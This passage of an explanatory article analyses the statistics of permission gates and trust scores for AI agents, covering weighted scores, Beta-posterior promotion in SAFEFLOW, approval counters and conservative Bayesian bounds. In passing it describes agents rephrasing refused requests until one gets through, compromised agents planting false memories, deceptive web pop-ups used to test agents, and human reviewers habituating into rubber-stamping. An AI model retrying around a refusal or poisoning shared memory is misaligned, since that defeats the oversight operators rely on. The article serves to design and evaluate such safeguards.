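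These figures don't estimate how often a gate would fail in practice, because half of the 174 cases were faulty by design and each of those represented a different trick, regardless of how common that trick is in real work. The code for the original gates is also private, so other researchers can't rerun the main experiment. The theorem and the arithmetic that made the published threshold so permissive don't depend on these figures or that code.

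### Dawes's case for simple scores

The best-known defence of rough weights is a psychology paper, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979). It calls a weighted sum "proper" if its weights are statistically fitted to past outcomes, and "improper" if they are chosen by intuition, equal or random. Microsoft's and AWS's trust scores are improper in this sense.

Improper models are surprisingly good. University of Oregon faculty rated 111 psychology graduate students some time after admission. The admissions committee's original judgements correlated only 0.19 with these ratings, though just 23 students could be compared. A model with fitted weights for test scores, college grades and the college's selectivity reached a correlation of 0.38 on new data, while a model with equal weights reached 0.48.

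Random weights also did well if they had the right sign. In a study of graduate students' grades at the University of Illinois, human judges' predictions correlated with the actual grades at 0.33 on average. Random weights averaged 0.51, and equal weights reached 0.60, slightly better than the 0.57 that fitted weights reached on new data.

One reason is that different weights often produce similar totals. If X and Y are uncorrelated measures on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80. Fitted weights are also unreliable with little data. According to Dawes, they need 15 to 20 observations per measure to beat equal weights on new cases. For AWS's five measures, that means 75 to 100 agents with known outcomes, which is more than a retailer with a handful of agents has.

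This is a good answer to the common complaint that nobody can justify a weight of 25% over one of 20% in a trust score. If the measures are sensible, the choice of weight probably has little effect on which agents score highest.

### From ranking to vetoing

Dawes was defending scores as a way to rank. Remus and Jenicke had objected that a correlation does not account for the consequences of wrong decisions. Dawes replied that most social choices are comparative. A department with a fixed number of places wants the best applicants, so it needs only a good ranking. A permission gate usually has to allow or refuse a single proposed action, and refusal is always an option. A good ranking is not enough for that, because if all of the retailer's agents are dangerous, so is the one with the highest score.

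Dawes's argument also requires that a higher mark on each measure predict a better outcome, whatever the other marks are. Severe failures violate this condition. If a refund agent is about to delete the customer database, its accuracy at refunds does not make the deletion more acceptable.

One hypothetical agent scores zero for safety and 100 on the other four measures, and another scores 75 on all five. With AWS's weights, their totals are 80 and 75, so without the safety floor, only the first could enter the trusted tier. Equal weights give the same totals. This insensitivity to weights helps with ranking, but it also means that small adjustments to them won't correct the mistake of trusting the unsafe agent.

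Still, simple scores can work for some yes-or-no decisions. In *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions* (2017), Jung, Concannon and colleagues studied 165,000 criminal cases in which a judge decided whether to release a defendant without bail. They scored defendants using only age and number of missed court dates. They estimated that releasing everyone who scored below 10.5 points would raise the share released from 69% to 84%, while missed court dates would rise only from 13.3% to 13.6%. The score did about as well as a machine-learning model with 64 inputs, and Jung and colleagues found similar results in 22 other datasets.

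This score is compensatory. A defendant over 50 with four missed court dates gets 10 points and is released, because age offsets the record. But Jung and colleagues derived the points from recorded outcomes and could estimate the effects of each threshold. Missed court dates were also common enough to count. An organisation with a new agent has few recorded outcomes, and perhaps no severe failures at all, so it can't check a threshold this way.

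A sensible approach is to apply the vetoes first and the weighted sum second. Besanson accepts weighted sums for choosing among options that already meet every hard requirement, and *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) likewise allows a weighted risk score only after the hard constraints are checked. The retailer could block forbidden actions, then use a score to decide which of the remaining refunds an employee should look at first.

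### The cost of many gates

Hard gates also produce errors, and these add up when an action must pass every gate. *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components* (Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger, 2015) analysed three medical exams at Heidelberg University that students had to pass separately. Its statistical model implied that 2.3% of the 147 students were unqualified. The three exams together caught 82% of the unqualified students, but only 36% of the students who failed were unqualified. Only a small share of the qualified students failed, but they made up most of the failures because nearly all the students were qualified.

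Retakes created the opposite problem. With two more attempts at each exam, over half of the unqualified students would eventually pass without learning anything more. An agent that can rephrase a refused request until one version gets through has the same advantage, so a gate needs to limit retries.

The same arithmetic applies to software. If an action must pass ten independent gates and each blocks 1% of harmless actions, together they block almost 10% of them. If only one action in 1,000 is harmful, nearly every blocked action is harmless, and the employees who review them may start approving everything. Operators so have good reason to reserve hard gates for severe failures and use a score for minor, reversible mistakes.

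## SAFEFLOW: promoting an agent on a Beta estimate of its reliability

*SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) sets rules for which information AI agents can see and act on. Unlike Microsoft's and AWS's trust scores, it bases promotions on a probability. An agent gets access to more sensitive information once its estimated probability of behaving properly exceeds a threshold, such as 0.98. The idea comes from a method for rating people who trade online.

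### The Beta reputation system

In 2002, eBay calculated a trader's reputation by adding up the ratings from other users. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) proposed a rating based on statistics. A seller with r units of positive feedback and s units of negative feedback gets a Beta(r + 1, s + 1) distribution, which is the posterior from a uniform prior. A buyer who is only partly satisfied can split the feedback, for example into half a unit of each kind. The system adds up the feedback from different buyers, giving less weight to feedback from buyers with poor reputations.

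Feedback on an expensive purchase can also count for more, so that a seller can't build a reputation on trivial sales. Jøsang and Ismail mention three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had earned by making honest sales and praising each other.

The system has to turn the distribution into a number that people can read. Jøsang and Ismail note that this could be the mean or the probability that the success rate lies in some range. They chose the mean, because most people are familiar with probabilities, and rescaled it to run from −1 to 1. Seven good reports and one bad one give Beta(8, 2), with a mean of 0.8 and a rating of 0.6. This works well enough for a buyer comparing sellers, but a permission gate has to decide whether one agent is reliable enough, and for that the probability that its success rate lies in a given range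 matters too.

Old feedback can mislead if a seller has changed, so the system can multiply the accumulated evidence by a "forgetting factor" before adding each new report. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), a study of language models that negotiate with each other repeatedly, compared four factors on the same records. The share of adversaries detected was 91.0% with a factor of 0.9, 89.8% without forgetting, and 86.5% with a factor of 0.5.

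But forgetting also limits how much trust an agent can earn. If each report adds one unit and the forgetting factor is 0.9, the evidence never exceeds ten units, and the mean never exceeds 11/12, or about 0.92. A gate with a threshold of 0.98 would then never promote an agent. SAFEFLOW instead counts only the last 100 operations.

### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Subjective logic, a system for reasoning with uncertain beliefs, describes the same distribution in another way. Jøsang, in *Belief Calculus*, divides a total of 1 into three parts:

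belief = r/(r + s + 2)

disbelief = s/(r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

The mean is the belief plus the base rate times the uncertainty. The base rate is the probability one would assign without any evidence, which is 0.5 for a uniform prior. With seven good reports and one bad one, the belief is 0.7, the disbelief 0.1 and the uncertainty 0.2, so the mean is again 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.8. An agent without a record has an uncertainty of 1.

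In this notation, two agents can have the same mean but different uncertainty. Suppose one agent has 49 clean operations and no failures, while another has 499 clean operations and nine failures. Both have a mean success rate of 98.04%, but the uncertainty is 0.039 for the first and 0.004 for the second. The 95% credible bound on the failure rate is 5.8% for the first agent and 3.1% for the second, even though only the second has failed.

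The uncertainty part depends only on the number of trials, not on how relevant they are. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, applied the formulas to software that detects traffic cones for a driver-assistance system. In tests, the software found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives an uncertainty of 0.0008. They then added uncertainty by hand because they did not know how good the test data were.

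### How SAFEFLOW raises and lowers access

SAFEFLOW gives every agent and every piece of information a numerical level, and lower numbers mean more trust or more sensitivity. An agent at level 3 can read and act on level-3 information. It can read level-4 information but must not act on it without a check, since the source is less trustworthy than the agent. It can't see level-2 information. If the retailer puts customers' card details at level 2, its refund agent needs a promotion from level 3 before it can use them.

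A separate language model, the verifier, has to approve every change of level. For promotions, Li and colleagues treat each of the agent's operations as a trial that either succeeds or fails. It fails if the agent commits a violation, such as producing harmful output or doing something unrelated to its task. From a uniform prior, each clean operation adds to the Beta parameter α and each violation adds to β. The verifier then compares the posterior mean with the threshold:

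α/(α + β) > 0.98

If the mean is higher, the agent moves up one level.

A success in this model means that no violation was detected, so the estimate doesn't cover wrong refunds that break no policy unless the retailer also counts them as failures.

Demotion doesn't use the estimate. After a violation, the verifier immediately moves the agent one level beyond that of the information it misused, so the agent can no longer see such information. An agent at level 2 drops to level 3 if it misuses level-2 information, and to level 5 if it misuses level-4 information. It therefore loses three levels for mishandling something fairly public but only one for mishandling something sensitive. There is some logic to this, because an agent that can't handle ordinary information shouldn't have secrets either.

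Herd and Heinemann also penalize violations immediately, and they describe their rule as non-Bayesian. An ordinary Beta update reacts slowly once the record is long, because one more failure hardly changes the mean. They preferred a rule that responds quickly to danger, even though its output is no longer an exact posterior.

SAFEFLOW can quickly reverse a demotion because its reliability estimate changes slowly. Suppose every operation counts equally and an agent commits a violation after 100 clean operations. The verifier demotes it, but its latest 100 operations include 99 clean ones and one violation, which gives a Beta mean of 100/102, or 98.04%. This is still above the threshold, so the agent immediately qualifies for promotion again.

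### A threshold on the mean and one on a credible bound

With a uniform prior and equal weights, a promotion takes 49 clean operations. After n clean operations, the posterior is Beta(n + 1, 1), and its mean is (n + 1)/(n + 2). This mean equals the 0.98 threshold after 48 operations and first exceeds it after 49.

At that point, the operator can't be at all sure that the agent's success rate is above 98%. Under Beta(50, 1), the probability that it is higher than 98% is

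1 − 0.98^50 = 0.64

So there is a 36% chance that the agent is worse than the threshold seems to require. For a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 2%, 0.98^(n+1) must be at most 0.05, where n is the number of clean operations. This takes 148 clean operations.

| Agent's record | Mean success rate | Probability that the failure rate is below 2% | 95% upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
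| 49 clean | 98.04% | 64% | 5.8% |
| 98 clean, 1 violation | 98.02% | 60% | 4.7% |
| 100 clean | 99.02% | 87% | 2.9% |
| 148 clean | 99.33% | 95% | 2.0% |
| 234 clean, 1 violation | 99.16% | 95% | 2.0% |

One violation doubles the number of clean operations an agent needs to pass a gate that uses the mean, from 49 to 98. Each further violation adds 49. If the gate uses the credible bound, one violation raises the number from 148 to 234.

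Other high thresholds give nearly the same result. For a threshold of 0.99, a gate that uses the mean requires 99 clean operations, and one that uses the 95% bound requires 298. At high thresholds, the mean gate promotes an agent with no failures when the probability that it meets the standard is about 63%, and the 95% gate requires about three times as many clean operations.

The mean is sometimes the right number to use. It is the model's probability that the next operation will succeed, and if every violation does the same amount of harm, it is enough to calculate the expected harm. It also partly reflects the length of the record, because the uniform prior keeps it low at first. But when an operator says that an agent "is at least 98% reliable", the probability that this is true depends on the whole distribution. SAFEFLOW could calculate that probability with one more line of code, but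 its decision rule uses only the mean, which shows that a Bayesian gate can represent uncertainty without using it in its decisions.

### Larger promotions and weighted operations

Li and colleagues want stronger evidence for larger promotions. For a move of one level, the verifier checks the last 100 operations. For two or more levels, it must check more, for example the last 150 or 200.

Reaching a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 2% takes 148 operations without a failure, so a window of 100 is too small. Even with no failures, it gives a probability of only 87%. A window of 200 with no failures gives 98%, so it could support a much more cautious rule.

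But the threshold on the mean stays at 0.98 as the window grows, while the prior's influence shrinks. A full window of 100 may contain one violation and a full window of 200 may contain three, so the tolerated share of violations rises from 1% to 1.5%. With three violations in 200 operations, the probability of a failure rate below 2% is 57%, which is lower than for the agent with 49 clean operations. The written rule also doesn't require a full window, so an agent with only 49 operations in its history has the same mean whether the window is 100 or 200. Requiring a higher credible probability for each additional level would match the stated aim better.

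These calculations give each operation a weight of 1. In SAFEFLOW, the weight depends on the level of the information involved:

weight = c × e^(−k × level)

Operations on more sensitive information, which has lower level numbers, count for more. Li and colleagues require c and k to be positive but don't give their values, and these determine which agents can be promoted. An agent with a clean record needs a total weight of more than 48 to be promoted. If c and k are both 1, an operation on level-3 information has a weight of about 0.05. The weights of a hundred such operations add up to about 5, so the mean stops at 86% and an agent that handles only level-3 information can never be promoted. If each operation had a weight of 10, five clean ones would be enough.

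*Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026) uses the same kind of weighting to estimate trust between machines that share what their sensors detect. It describes weighted evidence as a "generalized Bayesian update", so the practice has a theoretical basis. But a weight of 10 treats one operation as ten independent trials, so a probability of 95% calculated this way may not mean much. Whoever sets c and k is choosing points, much like the designer of a trust score, and should check the resulting estimates against how often agents later commit violations.

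### What the experiments measured

Li and colleagues tested SAFEFLOW on 332 scenarios with deceptive web pages, apps and operating-system screens. In one, a pop-up on a shopping site offers a 90% discount in exchange for the customer's social security number. Without SAFEFLOW, ten language models acted unsafely in 56% to 79% of the scenarios. With it, none acted unsafely in any scenario, and they completed 92% to 99% of the tasks correctly.

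With SAFEFLOW, each model took no unsafe actions in 332 scenarios. Assuming a uniform prior, the 95% upper bound on each model's rate of unsafe actions is 0.9% for scenarios of the same kind. SAFEFLOW also blocked all 440 harmful requests in AgentHarm, a separate benchmark. In 25 further scenarios, several agents had to share a document or database without corrupting it. GPT-4.1 succeeded in one of these without SAFEFLOW and in all 25 with it.

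The experiments don't test the trust estimate separately, because they compare agents with the whole of SAFEFLOW against agents without any of it. SAFEFLOW also includes the information levels, a log of every step and a verifier that examines suspicious content, and any of these could account for the improvement. The trust estimate uses a uniform prior and a window of 100, but the results don't include the agents' estimates, the number of promotions or the number of violations after a promotion.

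A direct test would record each agent's estimate at the time of promotion and then count violations over its next few hundred operations. If agents promoted at a mean of 98% then committed violations in about 2% of operations, the estimate would be calibrated. The same data would show whether a threshold on the credible bound prevents enough violations to justify the longer wait.

### SuperLocalMemory's additions and subtractions

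SuperLocalMemory stores information that several AI agents share on one computer. It keeps a trust score for each agent, because a compromised agent could plant false memories that mislead the others. An agent with a score below 0.3 can't write or delete anything. Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory*, calls the method a "Bayesian trust model" and defines it as follows:

new score = old score + δ/(1 + 0.01 × n)

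Here n is the number of signals the agent has already produced, and δ is a fixed amount for each kind of signal. For example, a consistent write raises the score by 0.01, and a contradictory one lowers it by 0.02. These changes shrink as the record grows, and after 100 signals they are half their original size. Every agent starts with a score of 1.

This is a trust score because the formula doesn't define an event that a score of 0.7 would be the probability of. If an agent produces only these two signals, its score tends to rise as long as fewer than a third of its writes are contradictory. An agent that contradicts established facts in 30% of its writes therefore stays near the top of the scale, assuming the software caps scores at 1. For the same agent, the mean of a Beta model of reliability would settle at 70%.

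The formula is surprisingly close to a probability model, though. Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by 100 shows that a consistent write adds 1/(100 + n) and a contradictory one subtracts 2/(100 + n). Now take a Beta prior whose two parameters add up to 99. If m is the current mean after n trials, the next trial changes it like this:

success: m + (1 − m)/(100 + n)

failure: m − m/(100 + n)

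The main difference is that the size of a Beta step depends on the current estimate. When the mean is high, a success adds little and a failure subtracts a lot. To turn the score into a probability, Bhardwaj would have to use these steps and define a trial, such as whether a write later proves correct. The score would also have to start below 1, because a prior mean of 1 gives failure zero probability. To use several kinds of signal, the model would have to include how often sound agents and compromised agents produce each one.

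The paper's evaluation uses a different rule from its formula. Each agent starts with a Beta(2, 1) prior, which has a mean of 0.67, and its score is the posterior mean. After 200 operations, harmless agents averaged about 0.95 and a malicious one scored 0.05. An agent that behaved well for 100 operations and then planted false memories for another 100 ended at 0.25, below the cut-off. If each operation had counted once, its score would have been 102/203, or 0.50, and it could have continued to write. The test must therefore have weighted the operations, but the paper doesn't give the weights. The results provide little evidence about how well the formula that adds and subtracts would work.

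A later version, described in *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (Bhardwaj, 2026), was also designed to use the score to forget memories from untrusted sources up to three times as fast as others. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) reports that this feature "has never had an effect". The software looked for each memory's author in a table that didn't contain authors, and assumed full trust when it found none. A neighbouring table contained the names, but only for about 70% of the memories.

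## Ten clean approvals: how much evidence a promotion needs

A common rule lets an agent act alone once a person has approved ten of its actions in a row. It is simpler than SAFEFLOW's rule and uses no probabilities. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) object that the number ten is arbitrary and calculate what should replace it.

Their company, Pheo, sells a permission gate for agents that run commands on a computer. The gate sorts each command into one of 33 classes, such as editing documentation or reading credentials, and keeps a separate counter for each class on each resource, such as a code repository. An approval adds one to the counter, and a rejection resets it to zero. When the counter reaches ten, the agent no longer has to ask for approval for that class of command on that resource. Thirteen classes, including deployments and destructive commands, always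 need approval. Taneja and Weber acknowledge that their product still uses a threshold of ten for all the others.

### From a tolerable failure rate to a number of trials

The operator starts by choosing a tolerable failure rate, e. An agent that fails at exactly this rate completes N independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − e)^N. If N is large enough to make that probability 5%, such an agent would rarely produce a clean record. Solving (1 − e)^N = 0.05 gives

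N = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − e)

rounded up to a whole number.

| Tolerable failure rate | Clean trials needed | Clean trials needed with a uniform prior | Average reviews until promotion for an agent at exactly this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 28 | 202 |
| 5% | 59 | 58 | 392 |
| 2% | 149 | 148 | 965 |
| 1% | 299 | 298 | 1,919 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 597 | 3,807 |

For ten clean trials, the same equation gives e = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 25.9%, so ten approvals can't rule out an agent that gets a quarter of its actions wrong. If all 50 actions in AWS's window are clean, they rule out error rates above 5.8%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives a quick approximation of these limits.

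Taneja and Weber suggest tolerating a 10% failure rate for documentation and tests, 5% for ordinary shell commands, and 2% for changes to business logic or software dependencies. By these standards, ten approvals are too few by a factor of 3 to 15. The tolerances are still matters of judgement, but it is much easier to discuss whether one bad dependency change in 50 is acceptable than whether the counter should stop at ten or twelve.

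### The classical bound and the Bayesian one

The 25.9% is a classical confidence bound. An agent with a failure rate of 25.9% or more would have at most a 5% chance of ten clean trials. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 25.9%, because assigning a probability to the failure rate requires a prior.

With a uniform prior, as in the earlier refund example, the exponent is N + 1 instead of N. The prior has the same effect as one more clean trial, so the bound after ten trials falls from 25.9% to 23.8%, and every requirement in the table falls by one. For long records, the two methods give practically identical results, but only with the uniform prior.

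### A counter that can restart

The formula assumes a single attempt at N trials, but Pheo's counter allows unlimited attempts. An agent with failure rate q needs on average

(1 − (1 − q)^N) / (q × (1 − q)^N)

reviewed actions to get N clean ones in a row. If it fails a quarter of the time, it reaches ten in a row after only 67 reviews on average. Longer runs delay bad agents but don't stop them. An agent that fails in exactly 10% of its actions will get 29 in a row after about 202 reviews.

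Taneja and Weber give most of the figures in the table's last column as the human effort needed for promotion. They tested their gate on an agent installing 53 skills, which are packages of written instructions for agents. The gate held an average of 2.7 ordinary shell commands per skill for approval. An agent at the limit of what the operator tolerates would need 392 reviews, so it would have to install about 143 skills before it could run such commands alone. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5% would need 69 reviews on average to get 59 clean actions in a row, or about 25 skills.

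Some rules remain valid however often the operator checks the record. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) uses one that works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and repeatedly bets half their money that the agent's next action will be clean, at odds that would be fair if the failure rate were 10%. Each clean action multiplies the money by 1.056, and each failure halves it. If the agent really fails 10% of the time or more, the gambler can't expect to make a profit, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. The operator can promote the agent when the gambler has $20, which takes 56 clean actions, or 69 with one failure along the way.

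A gambler who bet everything each time would need only 29 clean actions, as in the table, but would lose everything at the first failure. Pheo's counter works as if the gambler got a new dollar after each loss. In tests by Bhardwaj and colleagues, their rule wrongly certified a system at most 4.7% of the time.

Taneja and Weber also consider replacing the reset with a Beta posterior, which would keep the earlier record after a failure. With a uniform prior and a tolerance of 10%, one failure would raise the requirement from 28 clean actions to 44. They prefer the counter partly because an auditor can reproduce its decisions by counting, but an auditor could also reproduce the posterior's decisions from the counts of clean actions and failures.

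### Trials that succeed or fail together

Each of these requirements except the betting rule's assumes that trials are independent. Suppose the retailer's refund requests arrive in batches of ten, each about the same defective product, and the agent gets the whole batch either right or wrong. Sixty clean refunds would then amount to six independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be 39% instead of 5%.

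Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how strongly failures can cluster. They gave 6,000 retail and finance tasks to two copies of the same model, Mistral Small, with one copy passing its work to the other. The copies failed on 39% and 37% of the tasks. Both failed on 36.3%, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures had been independent. In 90% of the cases where at least one copy failed, both did. An error by the first copy could have misled the second, but in another experiment the overlap was still over 80% for copies that never saw each other's work.

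This experiment compared two copies on the same task, so it doesn't measure how one agent's successive actions are related. But it suggests that failures depend heavily on the task. If so, ten approvals of similar tasks are weak evidence of how the agent will do on different ones. The result is also a reason not to let a copy of the agent approve its actions. Using a different model as the second agent reduced the overlap only to between 74% and 79%.

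*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) concludes that wrongly assuming tests are independent can make reliability claims dangerously optimistic, but sometimes has little or no effect. It also finds that a perfect record can inspire less confidence than one with some failures. One possible reason is that a long perfect run may be a sign that the tests are all alike.

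### What an approval measures

A reviewer who catches mistakes can make an agent look better than it is. Taneja and Weber warn that a run of approvals may be evidence about the reviewer instead of the agent. A rejection restarts their counter but has no effect after that. Some mistakes never appear as rejections. If an employee changes a refund from $400 to $40 and then approves it, the counter may record a success, even though nobody will make that correction after the promotion.

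The operator wants to know how often the agent fails without review, and Taneja and Weber know of no way to work this out from approvals alone. The retailer could get better evidence by saving each refund as the agent first proposed it and checking it against the correct amount.

Careless reviewers cause the opposite problem, because they let mistakes count as successes. If a reviewer approves everything, every agent earns its promotion after ten actions. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a study of people who review code written by AI agents, found that approval rates rose over time while reviewers wrote 28% fewer comments. The study favours habituation as the explanation, though it can't rule out that reviewers had learned the agents deserved more trust. Justified trust alone wouldn't explain why they inspected the code less closely. Salerno and colleagues also caution that repeated approvals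 may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving.

### Many promotions and many actions

The 5% chance of error applies to each promotion separately. Taneja and Weber calculate that an operator with 100 counters should expect about five wrong promotions and has a 99.4% chance of at least one. These figures assume one attempt per counter and the worst case, in which the agent's failure rate is right at the limit for all 100. If the rate is that high for only 20, the expected number of wrong promotions is one. Restarts would increase these figures.

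To keep the chance of any wrong promotion below 5%, the operator could allow each of the 100 counters an error probability of 0.05%. For a tolerable failure rate of 5%, each counter would then need 149 clean trials instead of 59.

A low failure rate per action can also add up to many failures. At 0.5%, an agent that takes 1,000 unattended actions will fail five times on average and has a 99.3% chance of failing at least once. If the retailer wants a 90% chance of no failure in 1,000 refunds, the failure rate must be about 0.01%. The zero-failure formula then requires about 28,400 clean trials, and few organisations will ever have a record that long for severe failures.

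### Bayesian-Agent: posterior estimates against raw success rates

Organisations often have to act on far fewer outcomes than these formulas require. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of doing so in *Bayesian-Agent*. Their system manages an agent's skills, not its permissions. After each task, it records whether the agent succeeded, then decides whether to keep testing a skill, add a warning about a repeated mistake, split the skill, shorten it or retire it.

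One version of the system used the raw success rate, S/n for S successes in n tasks. The other used a posterior, which also accounted for details such as the type of task. In the simplest case, with a uniform prior, the posterior mean is (S + 1)/(n + 2). If an agent fails its first task, the raw rate is 0% and the posterior mean is 33%, so the raw version is more likely to overreact.

Wu and colleagues ran both versions on 40 financial tasks with two DeepSeek models. They used two harnesses (the programs that run a model and its tools), their own and an existing one called GenericAgent. The table shows how many tasks each version solved, along with the results for agents whose skills were not updated.

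| Harness and model | No skill updates | Raw success rate | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own harness, V4 Flash | 25 | 15 | 28 |
| Own harness, V4 Pro | 26 | 18 | 28 |
| GenericAgent, V4 Flash | 18 | 21 | 21 |
| GenericAgent, V4 Pro | 24 | 23 | 26 |

On Wu and colleagues' own harness, the posterior version beat the raw version by 13 and 10 tasks, mostly because the raw version did much worse than a version with no updates. The raw version often stopped before creating the file that the task required. The posterior version solved only two or three more tasks than the version with no updates in each of these rows, and differences that small could be due to chance. When they repeated the V4 Flash comparison there with the tasks in a different order, the posterior version solved 27 and the raw version again solved 15.

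The result is therefore better evidence that raw rates can mislead than that posteriors help. The posterior version also uses fixed cut-offs. For example, it retires a skill that has at least three failures and an estimated success rate below 45%. Wu and colleagues chose these cut-offs by judgement, as designers of trust scores do.

### When shrinkage helps

The posterior mean pulls the raw rate towards the prior mean, here 50%, which statisticians call shrinkage. This makes the estimate less sensitive to luck but biases it. For a true success rate θ, Wu and colleagues derive the average squared error of each estimate:

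raw rate: θ(1 − θ)/n

posterior mean: (nθ(1 − θ) + (1 − 2θ)²)/(n + 2)²

The posterior mean has the smaller error when θ(1 − θ) is at least n/(8n + 4). With one observation, this condition holds for success rates from 9% to 91%. As the record grows, the range narrows towards 15% to 85%.

Agents that deserve to act alone should have success rates well above this range. After ten trials of an agent with a 98% success rate, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is about 4 percentage points for the raw rate and 9 for the posterior mean. A uniform prior is therefore a poor choice for estimating a very good agent's reliability.

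But squared error penalizes too much caution and too much trust equally, and a permission gate usually shouldn't. After ten clean refunds, the raw estimate of the failure rate is zero, which passes any threshold, while the posterior mean is still 8%. If a prior mean of 50% is unrealistic, the operator can choose a better prior instead of abandoning priors.

### One run and repeated runs

Wu and colleagues also tested a mode that reruns only the tasks an agent failed. With GenericAgent and V4 Flash, this raised the share of financial tasks solved from 45% to 65%. The score can't fall in this mode. An agent can also pass and fail the same task on different runs, so it would probably have solved some of the failed tasks on a second attempt without any change to the skills.

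Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimate this variation in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* by giving each task its own success rate and Beta posterior. They tested GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model from March 2026, on 27 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches and several steps of reasoning. In a single run, the agent answered 17 correctly. After repeated runs, the most probable number of questions with a pass rate above 90% was six.

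A question with a pass rate of 60% will probably count as a success in a single run, but it isn't reliable. The single run's score of 63% is more comparable to the posterior for the average pass rate, which was centred on 54%, or about 15 questions per run. So the single run was somewhat high, but most of the difference between 17 and six comes from counting only reliable questions instead of every question that passed once.

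The figure of six is also uncertain, because Kher and colleagues stored 20 runs of each question. With a uniform prior, 20 successes in 20 runs still leave an 11% probability that the pass rate is below 90%. It takes 28 clean runs to bring that probability below 5%, as the table of requirements shows.

An agent's total score can stay steady while its individual results change. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) reports four full runs of another agent on 53 GAIA questions, with scores of 44, 43, 43 and 43. Even between the two most similar runs, the agent got five questions right in one run and wrong in the other.

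Averages can also hide a serious weakness. Kher and colleagues tested an older model, GPT-4o mini, on 100 harmful requests. It refused 95 of them more than 95% of the time, but there was a 90% probability that it refused at least one request less than 2% of the time. Similarly, the retailer's agent might be excellent at refunding whole orders and bad at refunding parts of them, so ten approvals of whole-order refunds would be a poor reason to let it handle partial refunds as well.

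Separate estimates for each kind of refund need more data, but the operator can choose where to collect it. Kher and colleagues' method runs whichever question is expected to reduce the uncertainty most. On GAIA and a benchmark of simulated household tasks, this took about 43% fewer runs than testing every question equally often. It saved no runs on the harmful requests at a threshold of 95%, because nearly all of them gave similar results. The posterior remains valid when earlier results determine what to test next, whereas the zero-failure formula requires a number of trials fixed in advance.

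## Conservative Bayesian inference: rare severe failures and the choice of prior

An operator usually has no severe failures on record, so the estimated rate of such failures depends heavily on the prior. Suppose the retailer's agent has issued 1,000 refunds without a severe failure. The 95% upper bound on its severe failure rate is 0.30% with a uniform prior and 0.19% with the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), another standard choice for assuming as little as possible. Bringing the bound below 0.1% would take 2,994 refunds without a severe failure under the uniform prior and about 1,920 under the Jeffreys prior.

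The uniform prior gives a probability of only 0.1% to failure rates below 0.1%, while the Jeffreys prior gives them 2%, though both sound neutral. When no failures have been observed, the Jeffreys upper bound on the failure rate stays about 36% lower than the uniform one, however long the record. If failures are common, the choice of prior hardly matters. After 100 failures in 10,000 trials, the two bounds differ by less than 1%.

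Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, explain why engineers only ever have records without severe failures to work from. If an underwater robot punctures a pipeline, its engineers redesign it, and the old record no longer describes the new robot. Ordinary Bayesian estimates based on such records can be far too optimistic, so Zhao and colleagues use a more cautious method, conservative Bayesian inference, for catastrophic failures.

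### A partial belief and the least favourable prior

The method needs only the part of a prior that the operator can justify, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. Infinitely many priors fit that statement. The method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the operator's claim, and the operator may claim only that much confidence. Bishop and colleagues introduced the idea in 2011, and others developed it for software such as the systems that shut down nuclear reactors. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extended it to self-driving cars, which do sometimes fail during testing.

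Suppose the retailer has this 90% confidence and wants to show, at 95% confidence, that the rate of severe failures is below 1 in 1,000. The least favourable prior has two parts:

- It places the whole 90% at exactly 1 in 10,000. This is the highest rate that the belief allows, so a clean record is least likely there and earns the least credit.
- It places the other 10% just above 1 in 1,000. Anything lower would satisfy the claim, and testing would expose a much higher rate sooner.

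The odds that the claim is true therefore start at 9 to 1. Each clean trial multiplies them by 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1. The required number of clean trials n satisfies

9 × (0.9999/0.999)^n = 19

n = ln(19/9) / ln(0.9999/0.999) ≈ 830

The zero-failure formula, which uses no prior, requires 2,995 clean trials. A prior that allows only two failure rates is unrealistic, but every other prior that fits the operator's statement gives at least 95% confidence after 830 clean trials.

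Zhao, Salako and colleagues compare their results with a study by the RAND Corporation. In 2013, human drivers in the US had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. By the classical formula, a self-driving car must cover 275 million miles without a fatality to show, at 95% confidence, that it is as safe as a human driver. With 90% prior confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, 69 million miles are enough, but with 10% prior confidence it takes 476 million.

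The refund agent's requirement is just as sensitive to the operator's starting confidence:

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Clean trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

The method saves testing only if the operator is at least 56% confident before testing starts. It is conservative only about what the operator leaves unstated, and it uses the stated belief without adjusting it. If operators who say they are 90% confident are right 60% of the time, 830 clean trials support 76% confidence under the least favourable prior, not 95%.

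### Targets that testing cannot reach

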